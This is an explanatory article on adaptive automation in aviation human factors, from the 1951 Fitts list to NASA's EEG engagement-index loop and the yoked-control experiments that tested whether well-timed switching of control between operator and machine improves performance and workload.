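# Adaptive automation from workload triggers to trust triggers

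## How did the division of work between people and machines become adjustable during the work?

Adaptive automation can move tasks between a person and a machine while the work is going on. For example, an autopilot might take over the steering when the pilot has too much to do and give it back when the workload drops. The idea comes from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits and air traffic control.

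Adaptive automation builds on an older activity, function allocation, which means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. For decades, designers made that decision on paper before the equipment was built, and the division stayed fixed for as long as the equipment was in service. A system that changes the division during the work needs a trigger, a measured event or state that causes the change. The search for a good trigger began in the 1970s, out of dissatisfaction with fixed allocation.

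### The Fitts list

The older way is usually named after Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, paid for a study of the human side of air traffic control, and Fitts assembled ten psychologists to write it. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered four arrangements for the future: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. To choose among them, they listed what people and machines each do better, in eleven short entries.

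Six of the entries favour humans, including the "ability to improvise and use flexible procedures" and the "ability to reason inductively". Five favour the machines of the day, including the "ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks" and the "ability to store information briefly and then to erase it completely".

The argument behind the list is more concrete than its entries. A person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal. In a 1947 experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft. Fitts and colleagues described man as "essentially a one-channel computer", able to handle several activities at once only after long practice. They acknowledged that some of their statements were little more than informed opinion, and that nobody could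 foresee what engineers would build later.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) describes a literal reading of the list, in which a designer automates whatever the machine does better and leaves the rest to the operator. In an air traffic control centre, the machine would work out arrival times, because that is computation, and make sure that no two aircraft receive the same block of airspace, because that is a routine check with no room for lapses. The controller would handle an emergency unlike any they had met before, because it calls for judgment. Once the designer has written the specification, engineers have built the equipment, and the staff have trained on it, the division of work is the same in the evening rush as at four in the morning.

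Fitts and colleagues knew that workload varies. They singled out the instrument approach, when a pilot must follow a descent path to the runway without seeing the ground, as a very busy time, and they discussed two ways to relieve the pilot. A radar operator on the ground could watch the aircraft's position and call out headings and rates of descent, or an airborne computer could show the pilot which bank and pitch changes to make. Either remedy takes away part of the job on every approach, whether or not the pilot is struggling.

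They also warned that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. They therefore doubted that an operator could watch an automatic system and then take over when it failed. Someone taking over needs to understand the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. They recommended that human tasks be active and that machines, as a rule, monitor people. A fixed allocation can therefore leave the operator with too much work at the peak or too little for the rest of the shift.

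### Objections to the list, and a defence of it

Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The nickname first appeared in 1970, according to de Winter and Dodou, and by then the list had already been criticized. They quote a 1963 critique by Jordan, who thought the individual entries were correct in every version he had seen but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that once a designer describes a human function in the terms used for machines, an engineer can in principle build a machine that performs it better, so the method ends up designing the person out. Jordan and those who followed him held that people and machines complement each other, so designers should focus on how the two work together.

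Fitts had independently run into a similar difficulty. In a 1962 paper, he argued that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could presumably build a device to do the same. A function would then be left to people only because psychologists did not yet understand how people perform it. In the same paper, he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

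Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. They argue that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to the automation. They would ask how people and machines can work together instead of who does what. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole discipline. It argues that human engineering set out from the start to use training, design and automation to make people perform more like the machines it compared them with.

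De Winter and Dodou defend the list, partly by reinterpreting it as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made. They judge it by six criteria, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it applies to new cases. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that functions get automated where the machine clearly outperforms the person. They point out that theories of complementarity are hard to test and leave designers without a definite answer about whether to automate a given function. They also show that Fitts and colleagues anticipated much of the later criticism in 1951, warning, for instance, that a pilot who depends too much on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control.

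The defence works better for the people who wrote the 1951 list than for anyone who wants to use it. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, as a theory, is not there to guide engineering decisions, which is the use that Dekker and Woods attack. De Winter and Dodou answer Jordan by arguing that the list reserves for people the abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, including inductive reasoning. Yet they also grant that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning into computers, and each such advance moves the boundary in the direction Jordan predicted. The list is still useful as a first approximation. Practitioners seem to have treated it that way, since a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique of function allocation.

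Unlike these objections, a further one strictly requires an allocation that changes during the work. Looking back in 1994, the engineer William Rouse wrote that frustration with the list had led to the very simple insight that in many situations either the human or the computer could do a task acceptably. In those situations, comparing their abilities does not settle who should do the task, and a designer may as well ask which of the two is free.

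### Rouse's proposal: allocate by momentary load

In 1977 Rouse proposed that a system should allocate tasks according to the operator's current workload. De Winter and Dodou class his paper with models from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. A simple example shows why that approach suits the problem. If requests reach a controller at random and each takes forty seconds on average, the controller can handle ninety an hour. In the standard model of a single server, with service times that also vary at random, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the service rate and λ is the arrival rate. That average is two minutes at sixty requests an hour and six minutes at eighty. A third more traffic triples the delay, even though the controller's ability and equipment have not changed.

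If a computer can handle some of these requests acceptably, sending it twenty an hour during the peak brings the delay back to two minutes. Sending it the same twenty in a quiet hour gains very little and takes work from a person who may already have too little to do. The better allocation depends on the load, which the designer cannot know in advance.

By 1988 Rouse had turned the proposal into criteria for what he called adaptive aiding. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) quotes them at length. Under these criteria, the aid should give more help once task demands would otherwise degrade human performance unacceptably. Interaction between person and aid should become more streamlined as demands increase, because exchanging information with the aid also takes effort. Rouse thought the aid would quite likely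 have to start the change itself.

Rouse's reason is the situation of the person who needs help, "whose excess task demands have created a situation requiring aiding". To ask for assistance, an operator has to notice the overload, decide which task to give up, and operate the control that hands it over. These extra tasks arrive when the operator has the least capacity for them. In the passage, Rouse presented this as likely, arguing from how overload works and citing no experiment. He also did not discuss there whether operators would tolerate a machine that shifted control without being asked, which became a separate dispute.

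That dispute depends on a distinction between two kinds of system. In adaptable automation, only the operator can change the allocation of work. An ordinary autopilot that the pilot engages by pressing a button is adaptable, however sophisticated it is. In adaptive automation, the system itself can also change the allocation during the work. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, take the distinction from a 2001 taxonomy by Scerbo, under which the operator of an adaptive system may also make changes.

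### Mental workload and the level of autonomy

Rouse's scheme depends on mental workload, which nobody can observe directly. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. It depends on both the person and the task, so the same landing approach in the same weather may leave one pilot with capacity to spare and another with none. Specialists roughly agree on this much, but their precise definitions differ. Prinzel and colleagues describe psychologists who define workload by the perceptual and cognitive demands on the operator, and engineers who prefer definitions based on the scheduling of several tasks or on control theory. They report an emerging consensus that workload has several dimensions and that no single measurement technique captures it.

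In 1985 John Reising described a future cockpit that would monitor the pilot's workload continuously and reallocate functions whenever it went too high or too low. Such a system needs specific values at which to make a change, but neither Reising nor Rouse gave any, as Prinzel and colleagues note.

A designer also has to decide how much of a task to transfer between person and machine. The level of autonomy, usually called "level of automation" in the older literature, is how much of a task the machine decides and carries out without the person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale in 1978, from wholly manual to wholly automatic. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, illustrates the range with parts of a car. The driver puts the car into gear. The radio's preset buttons narrow the stations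 to a few, and the driver chooses among them. The antilock brakes work out the pressure for each wheel and apply it without notifying the driver.

The distinctions that matter most in a cockpit are in the middle of the scale. At one step the computer suggests options and recommends one. At a higher step it chooses an action and performs it if the human approves, and at a still higher step it performs the action unless the human objects. These last two steps may produce identical flights as long as the pilot is attentive, but when the pilot is too busy to answer, the computer acts only at the higher one.

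In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by splitting a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A collision-warning system might gather and analyse radar returns with no human help but leave the choice of manoeuvre entirely to the crew. An adaptive system can therefore take over a small part of a task without taking the controls away from the pilot.

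### Five kinds of trigger

In 1992, Parasuraman and four colleagues addressed the question that Rouse and Reising left open by naming five candidates for the signal that starts a change of control: critical events, operator performance, physiological measures, models of the operator, and hybrids of these. Bailey and colleagues describe how each works. The pilot on an instrument approach will be the example for comparing them. Any trigger can fail by changing control when the operator's state does not warrant it (a false trigger) or by leaving control unchanged when the operator's state does warrant a change (a missed trigger).

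In the critical-events method, designers list in advance the events that will change the allocation. If a warning of conflicting traffic sounds during the approach, the autopilot might take over the descent while the pilot looks for the other aircraft. The method is flexible if the designers have planned well, and in military aircraft it fits existing tactics and doctrine. But the allocation doesn't depend on how the pilot or the system is doing. A pilot who had already seen the traffic and was coping easily would still lose the controls, and an overwhelmed pilot would get no help unless a warning sounded.

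Performance measurement looks at the results of the pilot's work. The system compares the aircraft's actual path with the expected one, and when the deviation grows too large, it assumes the pilot's workload is high and takes over part of the flying. Critics have called the method too general and said it needs too much information, since judging what counts as a deviation requires a massive database of operator performance. The method also needs some performance to measure, and Prinzel and colleagues observe that people working with automated systems often do very little that a computer could record, even when they are thinking hard. On an approach, it detects overload only after the aircraft has left its path.

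Physiological measures can be recorded continuously and don't depend on visible behaviour. Sensors record heart rate variability, pupil diameter, eye blinks or the electrical activity of the brain (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and the system changes the allocation of tasks when the signal moves out of a chosen range. For instance, if a pilot's heart signal moved out of range as he neared the runway, the system would take over managing the radio frequencies. The signals are hard to interpret, however. Prinzel and colleagues, who were building such a system at NASA around an EEG signal, wrote that the precise origin and meaning of the EEG were not known. They also conceded that proposals for physiological triggers far outnumbered reported studies.

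A system can also use a model of the operator to predict workload from the current state of the aircraft, external events, the pilot's expected actions and his past behaviour. It might calculate that lowering the landing gear, setting the flaps and answering the tower will together take longer than the time left before the aircraft reaches the runway, and hand one of these tasks to the machine before the pilot falls behind. Methods that wait for signs of strain cannot act this early. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations work outside the laboratory. They cite a 2008 system for cars that estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and used the estimate to delay messages on the dashboard. It gave a precise number, but the model left out many influences on real drivers.

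Hybrids combine several of these sources, so that one can compensate for the weaknesses of another. A system might relieve the pilot only when a traffic warning sounds and his heart signal also suggests strain. The designer must then decide what happens when the sources disagree. Suppose that each of two sensors fires wrongly 10 per cent of the time when the pilot is fine and misses 20 per cent of real overloads, and that their errors are independent. If the system waits for both to fire, false triggers fall to 1 per cent but missed triggers rise to 36 per cent. If either sensor is enough, missed triggers fall to 4 per cent but false triggers rise to 19 per cent. A hybrid can do better than its parts, but the designer still has to choose which kind of error is more acceptable for the pilot.

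### Trust and reliance

Nothing on the 1992 list refers to what the operator thinks of the machine. Trust is the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve the goal under uncertainty. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the machine in control or taking over. The two often go together, but one doesn't always indicate the other. A pilot who doubts the autopilot may leave it engaged because he is too busy to take over, and a pilot who trusts it completely may fly by hand to keep in practice.

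Bailey and colleagues cite studies of adaptable systems from the early 1990s in which operators overwhelmingly preferred to keep manual control, even of tasks they could have automated. Researchers who tried to explain such choices looked at operators' trust, their confidence in their own skill, and the complexity of the task. A pilot who declines the autopilot may distrust it or may believe that he flies better, and a record of who held the controls doesn't show which.

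## How did NASA's EEG system decide when to switch control?

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University built a physiological trigger and tested it on people. One of their main concerns was operators having too little to do, a problem Fitts and colleagues had already warned about. Aviation incident reports described crew members who had daydreamed, "spaced out" from boredom or focused too narrowly. Pope and Bogart named these "hazardous states of awareness" in 1992, according to *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001).

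Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described the system that the later experiments built on. It was a biocybernetic loop, a closed loop in which a bodily signal changes the task and the task then changes the signal. They presented it as a way to evaluate designs for automated flight decks. A designer would run the loop, see which mix of manual and automated tasks kept an operator's engagement steady, and treat that mix as the best one. The same equipment could also serve as a live controller, which is how most of the later experiments used it.

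Participants in these experiments sat at a desktop computer. Most worked on the Multi-Attribute Task battery, a program whose four windows imitate parts of a flight crew's job, namely monitoring gauges, tracking a target, handling communications and managing fuel. The experimenters usually let the loop control only the tracking window. In that window, a circle about a centimetre across drifts around, and the participant uses a joystick to hold it over a small cross in the centre. In automatic mode, the computer keeps the circle in place and the participant watches.

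### From the scalp to the engagement index

The participant wears an elastic cap fitted with electrodes. The system reads four of them: Cz at the crown of the head, Pz behind it on the midline, and P3 and P4 to the left and right of Pz. The signal at each site is a mixture of rhythms, and the system measures its power, or strength, in three frequency bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22).

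Prinzel and colleagues summarize the usual interpretation of these bands. Beta activity predominates in an alert person doing something very demanding, alpha is stronger in someone awake but less alert, and theta takes over with drowsiness. The engagement index combines all three in one ratio:

engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The index rises when beta grows or when alpha and theta shrink. The factor of 20 does not affect when the system switches, because it also multiplies the participant's baseline. Part of the inspiration for the index came from Lubar's finding that the ratio of beta to theta distinguished children with attention deficit disorder from other children.

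Bailey and colleagues give the fullest account of the computation. Their equipment sampled each site 200 times a second and cut the signal into 2.56-second segments of 512 samples. The software first faded each segment in and out, since an abrupt start or stop would add frequencies absent from the brain signal. It then used a Fourier transform to separate the segment into its component frequencies and calculated the power in each band as a percentage of the total. The resulting index varies between about 2 and 20.

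Blinks and eye movements also produce voltages at the scalp, often much larger than the brain's. The software therefore ignored any segment in which the voltage went too far above a preset limit. Bailey and colleagues report that this typically removed less than 1 per cent of a participant's data.

The system averaged the index over a window of recent data, rather than acting on single segments, and moved the window forward every two seconds. The window was 40 seconds long in the first replication of the 1995 study and 20 seconds in later versions. A longer window smooths out more noise, but the average takes longer to reflect a real change in the person.

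### A worked example

Suppose the system measured a participant's baseline index as 7.8 before the session, and she is now tracking by hand. Theta makes up 30 per cent of her EEG power, alpha 24 per cent and beta 27 per cent, so her index is 20 × 27 / (24 + 30), or 10.0. (These numbers are invented.) Because 10.0 is above her baseline, the system classifies her as highly engaged and automates the tracking.

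She now has nothing to do except watch the circle. Theta rises to 36 per cent and alpha to 32 per cent, while beta falls to 17 per cent, so each new reading of the index is 20 × 17 / (32 + 36), or 5.0. The system doesn't respond immediately, because its 20-second window holds ten readings and at first nine of them come from manual tracking. Each update replaces a 10 with a 5 and lowers the average by 0.5. After four updates the average is 8.0, still above the baseline. The fifth update brings it to 7.5, and the system returns the joystick to her after ten seconds of automatic control.

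Her readings return to 10.0 as soon as she starts tracking. For the next five updates, each new 10 replaces an old 10, so the average stays at 7.5. The sixth update replaces a 5, which raises the average to 8.0, and the system automates the task again after twelve seconds of manual control. If she kept responding in exactly this way, control would switch about 87 times in a 16-minute session.

Real participants switch less regularly, but at a similar pace. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the tracking task stayed in automatic mode for an average of ten seconds at a time. Prinzel and colleagues counted about 69 switches in 16 minutes, or one every 14 seconds. Pilots would not want to give up and take back an aircraft's controls that often. Such rapid switching suits a laboratory task that a person can drop and resume without catching up on what happened in between.

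### Negative and positive feedback

The rule in the example is negative feedback because the system counteracts changes in the participant's engagement, just as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Under positive feedback, the system reinforces those changes by giving the participant manual control when her index is high and automating the task when it is low.

With the invented numbers, positive feedback would never switch modes. The participant's index is 10.0 while she tracks by hand, so the system would leave her in manual mode, and her index would stay at 10.0. If she had started in automatic mode, her index of 5.0 would have kept her there. But a real person's attention also drifts for reasons unrelated to the task, which eventually moves the index across the baseline. Positive feedback therefore produces long episodes of varying length, while negative feedback produces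 short, fairly regular ones.

Pope and colleagues used this contrast to choose among possible indices. Nobody had an independent, second-by-second record of engagement to check a formula against, so they tested whether each formula behaved in the loop as control theory predicts. With a good index, the system should be stable under negative feedback, which here means short oscillations around a middle level, and unstable under positive feedback.

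An index made of random noise would cross the baseline equally often under both rules, because the rules differ only in which mode they assign to each side of the baseline. An index can produce more switches under negative feedback only if it tends to rise when the person takes over the task and fall when the machine does. A large difference between the two conditions is therefore evidence that the index responds to the mode of the task, but not that it responds to mental engagement in particular, since other things also change with the mode, including hand movement on the joystick.

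### The 1995 study and its replication

Pope and colleagues tested their participants with four candidate formulas and three control formulas. The ratio of beta to the sum of alpha and theta gave the clearest contrast. But the evidence was thin. Freeman (1995) points out in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* that the study had only six participants and reported only how often the mode changed under each kind of feedback. So it could not show whether anyone tracked better with the loop than without it.

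Freeman, a psychologist at Old Dominion, repeated the experiment with 36 students. He assigned twelve to each of three indices: the full ratio, beta divided by alpha, and 1 divided by alpha. After five minutes of practice, each student completed three 16-minute trials that alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback. The other three windows of the battery stayed automatic.

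The full ratio again produced more switches under negative feedback in all three trials, so neither practice nor fatigue removed the effect within the session. The other two indices showed no consistent pattern and, if anything, tended to produce more switches under positive feedback. The result supports Pope and colleagues' choice of the full ratio, with a sample six times as large as theirs.

Freeman also measured tracking error, the typical distance between the circle and the cross. It averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, 8 per cent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. He called the improvement small but significant, and argued that a loop that switched as predicted would have little practical value unless people performed better with it. Technical problems left him with performance data from only the last 18 students, six for each index.

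This improvement is hard to attribute to the EEG signal. It did not differ reliably among the three indices, although only the full ratio had produced more switching under negative feedback. With six people per index, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The error scores also came only from periods of manual control. If people track less accurately the longer they hold the joystick, a system that keeps those periods short will lower the average error regardless of the EEG signal. Later experiments addressed this problem with yoked controls, who received another participant's exact schedule of switches.

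The comparison with positive feedback is also of limited value, because positive feedback is a deliberately bad rule. It takes the task away from people as they disengage and leaves them with it as they become more engaged. Outperforming ordinary manual control or a fixed division of work would be a stronger result, but Freeman's experiment included neither comparison.

### From slope to baseline

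The worked example used the later switching rule, which compares the index with the participant's own baseline. Pope and colleagues, and Freeman in his replication, had used the slope of the index instead. Under negative feedback, their system automated the task when the index was rising and returned it to the participant when the index was falling, regardless of its level.

Prinzel and colleagues explain that this rule could switch control the wrong way because it ignored how the index compared with the participant's baseline. If the participant with a baseline of 7.8 has almost stopped paying attention and her index climbs from 5.0 to 5.4, the slope is positive and the system automates the task, although she is still far below her normal level and needs something to do. If her index slips from 11.0 to 10.6 during intense effort, the system gives the task back to her. The baseline rule would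 leave her the task at 5.4 and automate it at 10.6.

The moving average may have another weakness. Successive 40-second windows share 38 seconds of data. If the slope is the difference between successive averages, its direction depends only on whether the index is higher in the newest two seconds than in the two seconds that just dropped out of the window. A brief fluctuation 40 seconds ago could then affect whether control is manual or automatic now.

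Freeman had doubted the slope rule because of an anomaly in his own data. In an ideal system, he wrote, negative feedback would keep brain activity about the same in automatic and manual modes, and positive feedback would drive it to the extremes. Alpha power came close to this pattern. But beta power rose as much in automatic mode under negative feedback as in manual mode under positive feedback, and theta power fell correspondingly. He proposed that future studies use the absolute value of the index and vary the length of the window and the size of the change needed to switch modes.

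By 1997 the group had a version that compared the index with each participant's average during a baseline period. According to Prinzel and colleagues, it switched about as often as the slope version and produced similar EEG data, but it improved tracking and moderated workload more. They also prefer it because a slope shows only whether engagement is rising or falling. That may be enough when a task is either manual or automatic, but choosing among several levels of automation requires a measure of how engaged the person is.

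However, the baseline rule did not produce Freeman's ideal system. In the 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, the index under negative feedback averaged about 8 in manual mode and between 11 and 12 in automatic mode. Under positive feedback, almost the same two averages appeared in the opposite modes. Some gap is unavoidable because the rule assigns high readings to one mode and low readings to the other. But if negative feedback had held engagement near the baseline, the gap should have been smaller than under positive feedback, and it was not. The main difference was that the system switched modes every 14 seconds under negative feedback and every 19 seconds under positive feedback.

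The choice of baseline also affects what a reading means. Prinzel and colleagues recorded theirs while participants sat quietly, for five minutes with their eyes open and five with their eyes closed, so a reading above it means that a person is more engaged than at rest. Bailey and colleagues averaged readings from a 20-minute practice session on the tasks themselves, so a reading above their baseline means that a person is more engaged than she usually is at this work. The second comparison is closer to what a designer needs to know when deciding whether to take a task away.

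### Beyond the tracking task

The group then varied almost every part of the system. In *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Regulating Operator Engagement*, Prinzel (1995) had participants perform either one or three tasks from the battery and reported that the loop was sensitive to the extra workload. In *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) compared electrodes over the frontal, parietal and temporal parts of the head.

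Freeman conceded that tracking does not resemble the work in a modern airliner, where pilots mostly monitor automation and respond when it fails. *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000) therefore used a monitoring task. Participants watched a pair of vertical lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and responded when the lines were slightly taller than usual. The loop now changed how often the lines appeared, starting at 20 times a minute, instead of moving a task between person and machine.

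The new version also had a neutral zone extending 0.4 standard deviations above and below the baseline. For a participant with a baseline of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the zone would run from 7.2 to 8.4. Under negative feedback, the lines appeared 60 times a minute when the index fell below the zone and six times a minute when it rose above it. Fluctuations inside the zone had no effect, whereas under the plain baseline rule a movement from 7.7 to 7.9 changed the mode.

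Participants under negative feedback detected a larger share of the taller lines in the last ten minutes than in the first, while the share detected by those under positive feedback fell to less than half. However, the groups did not differ reliably over the whole session, and the yoked partners of the negative-feedback group also did better towards the end.

Two further groups saw the lines at a constant rate, and their results complicate the reasoning behind the loop. The group that saw 60 flashes a minute had a higher engagement index than the group that saw six, but detected fewer of the targets. Speeding up the task can therefore raise the index while making the person worse at the job. In the tracking experiments, the designers could assume that giving people the joystick would engage them and do no harm, but a monitoring task has no equivalent remedy. The researchers nevertheless continued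 in this direction. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2004) tested an adaptive system on people who spent 40 minutes looking for a green letter K among other items.

### From switching tasks to training people

Another line of work began after Prinzel and other members of the group built a version that divided the index into six levels. In their report on self-regulation, Prinzel and colleagues wrote that switching improved performance only when engagement was very low or very high. In the middle of the range, it made performance worse because people tracked badly just after a change of mode. The researchers concluded that a system should intervene only at the extremes, and that operators might learn to avoid the extremes by themselves.

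An experiment tested the idea on 18 people in three groups. One group trained with feedback from their own EEG to learn what different levels of engagement felt like. The second received random feedback, and the third received none. Everyone then did a tracking task, which the system switched among three difficulty levels according to their EEG. The trained group tracked more accurately, reported less workload on the NASA-TLX post-task questionnaire, and caused fewer changes of level. Attention from the experimenters alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the random-feedback group received it too, but the groups were very small.

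*Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais, Pope and colleagues at NASA Langley and ISAE, an aerospace institute in Toulouse, describes later work. They regard mental workload as an ill-defined and rather unspecific measure, like a thermometer reading, and prefer to distinguish several ways attention can fail. A person may disengage because a task is boring or impossibly hard, become over-engaged and concentrate on one problem while ignoring an alarm, or be unable to focus on anything, a state they compare to panic.

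The 1990s loop could not make these distinctions because its single index could only be high or low. It treated a high value as a reason to relieve the operator of a task. But a pilot absorbed in one faulty instrument might also have a high value, and he would need something to redirect his attention. Stephens and colleagues therefore propose a system with a catalogue of possible responses and a second, slower loop that chooses among them. The target level of engagement would vary with the situation, such as the phase of flight.

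Researchers later took the index from desktop experiments to real flight. Stephens and colleagues cite a study by Dehais and others that linked the index to episodes in which over-engaged pilots failed to hear an alarm. That study used the index as a measurement. Neither Stephens and colleagues nor the earlier NASA reports describe a flight in which an EEG signal transferred control between a pilot and an aircraft.

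Stephens and colleagues describe airline training in more detail than any other application. While a crew flies a simulator, sensors record their physiological signals, and machine-learning programs estimate the state of each trainee's attention using patterns learned from simpler tasks. The instructor sees the estimates as gauges beside live video of the cockpit, decides which are worth passing on, and discusses those with the trainees after the session. The system does not switch control of the simulator. This approach is modeled on training in which pilots experience a shortage of oxygen under supervision so that they will recognize the symptoms later.

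Stephens and colleagues also mention a possible return to adaptive automation, in a vehicle that drives itself part of the time. The vehicle would monitor its operator's mental state to assess whether they were fit to take back control.

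## Did well-timed switching help, or only switching itself?

When the EEG loop switches control between the participant and the automation every fourteen seconds, it times the switches to her engagement, but it also makes her take over the task very often. Either could improve her tracking. If frequent takeovers are enough, switching on a timer would work as well as switching based on EEG.

### Why frequent returns to manual control may help

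Researchers had already tried switching automation on a timer. In a 1995 experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, six pilots tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored systems through nine five-minute trials. The trials combined three levels of tracking difficulty with automation cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. According to Prinzel and colleagues' account of the study, the pilots tracked significantly better with 15-second cycles, and their mental workload did not differ among the three cycle lengths.

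A timer switches control regardless of the operator's state, but it could still help. A short turn at the joystick ends before accuracy has much time to decline. An operator who takes over regularly also stays in practice and keeps track of what is happening in the task, knowledge that Fitts and colleagues thought a passive monitor would lack. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found a similar benefit in a monitoring task in 1993. After a temporary return to manual control, both pilots and non-pilots made fewer omissions, and repeated returns had a more lasting effect.

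But frequent switching also takes effort. Hadley, Prinzel and two colleagues compared the same three cycle lengths with nine people, who listened for occasional high tones while they tracked. Tracking was again best with 15-second cycles, but this time the participants rated that schedule as more work. The researchers also measured the P300, a peak in brain voltage about a third of a second after a rare or unexpected event. A small or late P300 usually means the main task leaves little capacity for the event. In the five seconds after each switch, the P300 was smaller and later on the 15-second schedule than on the slower ones. The researchers concluded that the participants tracked better by working harder.

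The same explanation could apply to the earlier EEG experiments, because negative feedback produced more switches than positive feedback.

### How a yoked control separates the two explanations

To test whether adaptive switching adds anything to a fixed schedule, Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 students into three groups of twelve. For the adaptive group, the EEG loop controlled when the tracking task switched, in one 16-minute trial under negative feedback and another under positive feedback. Each person in the second group was a yoked control, who received the same schedule of switches as one adaptive participant. The third group received as many switches as the adaptive group on average, but at random times.

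Suppose an adaptive participant's index falls below her baseline 40 seconds into the trial, and the system gives her the joystick. Her yoked partner also gets the joystick at 40 seconds, even if his own index is far above baseline. Over the trial, both track by hand the same number of times and for just as long each time, but both sets of switches depend on her brain activity, not his.

If frequent switching alone helps, all three groups should do better on the schedules from negative feedback, which contain more switches, and the groups should perform equally well. If the timing of the switches helps, only the adaptive group should benefit from negative feedback, and it should then outperform both control groups.

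### The results of the 2001 experiment

The results matched the timing explanation. The loop switched control 68.92 times per trial under negative feedback and 50.83 times under positive feedback, or once every 14 and 19 seconds. The adaptive participants spent about the same time in manual mode under both rules, so they did not simply have less to do under negative feedback.

Tracking error averaged 8.55 in the adaptive group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. These averages are an imprecise test of timing because each combines a trial under negative feedback with one under positive feedback. Comparing the effect of the feedback rule across groups is a more precise test. That effect differed between groups, and tracking was best in the adaptive group under negative feedback.

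A rough estimate from the published variance table suggests that good timing cut error almost in half. The estimate assumes that the yoked and random groups responded alike to the two kinds of schedule. In that case, the adaptive group's error was about 5.8 under negative feedback and 11.3 under positive feedback, while the other two groups' error stayed between about 10 and 11.5 under both.

Workload showed the same pattern. The adaptive group's mean NASA-TLX rating was 63.70, against 88.04 in the yoked group and 88.50 in the random group. Prinzel and colleagues also give the adaptive group's ratings as 72.50 under negative feedback and 87.66 under positive feedback, but these average 80.08, so they cannot belong to a group whose mean was 63.70. The average of the three group means is also exactly 80.08, which suggests that the two figures describe all 36 participants and are mislabelled.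 The report also gives two different values for the same test statistic on the tone-counting task. These inconsistencies make its exact numbers less reliable than the overall pattern.

The tone-counting task checked how much capacity the tracking left over. In each trial, participants had to count 96 high tones played among 864 low ones. The adaptive group counted 94.32 on average under negative feedback and 83.29 under positive feedback. The yoked and random groups counted between 84 and 88 under either kind of feedback. The P300 that followed the high tones was also about twice as large in the adaptive group under negative feedback as in any other condition. This agreement is useful because people can adjust their questionnaire answers to please an experimenter much more easily than they can change their P300.

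Prinzel had already presented this experiment as his doctoral dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998), so the dissertation and the 2001 report count as one piece of evidence.

Prinzel and colleagues' results suggest that good timing adds something to frequent switching, but they cannot show how much frequent switching achieves without it. The yoked and random groups gained little from the busier schedule, but the two schedules differed by only five seconds per switch (14 versus 19 seconds). Scallen and his colleagues had compared 15 seconds with 30 and 60, and a benefit that appears over that range could easily be too small to detect over five seconds. Prinzel and colleagues also had no comparison group that tracked by hand throughout.

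The adaptive group under positive feedback performed about as well as the two control groups, which is also a little puzzling. If timing matters, we might expect positive feedback to do more harm than switches unrelated to the person's state. Perhaps 16 minutes of tracking is too short for the harm to show, or twelve people are too few.

### Did the automation tidy up the tracking?

In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, who tested a physiological trigger on drone operators, objected to the tracking scores. The cursor reset during automatic mode, so participants may have made smaller errors afterwards simply because they started from a better position.

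An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a participant's error is usually 12, but starts at zero when she takes over from the computer and climbs steadily back to 12 over four seconds. If she then tracks by hand for 14 seconds, her error averages 6 for the first four seconds and 12 for the other ten, or 10.3 overall. If she tracked by hand for the whole trial, it would average 12. The automation would therefore lower her measured error by 14 per cent without making her any better at tracking.

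This is a serious problem for comparisons with purely manual work. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Prinzel's group, in which people tracked about 15 per cent better with the EEG loop than without any automation. A reset like the one in the example could produce nearly all of that improvement. It could also contribute to the advantage of short cycles, if the automation in those experiments re-centred the target the same way.

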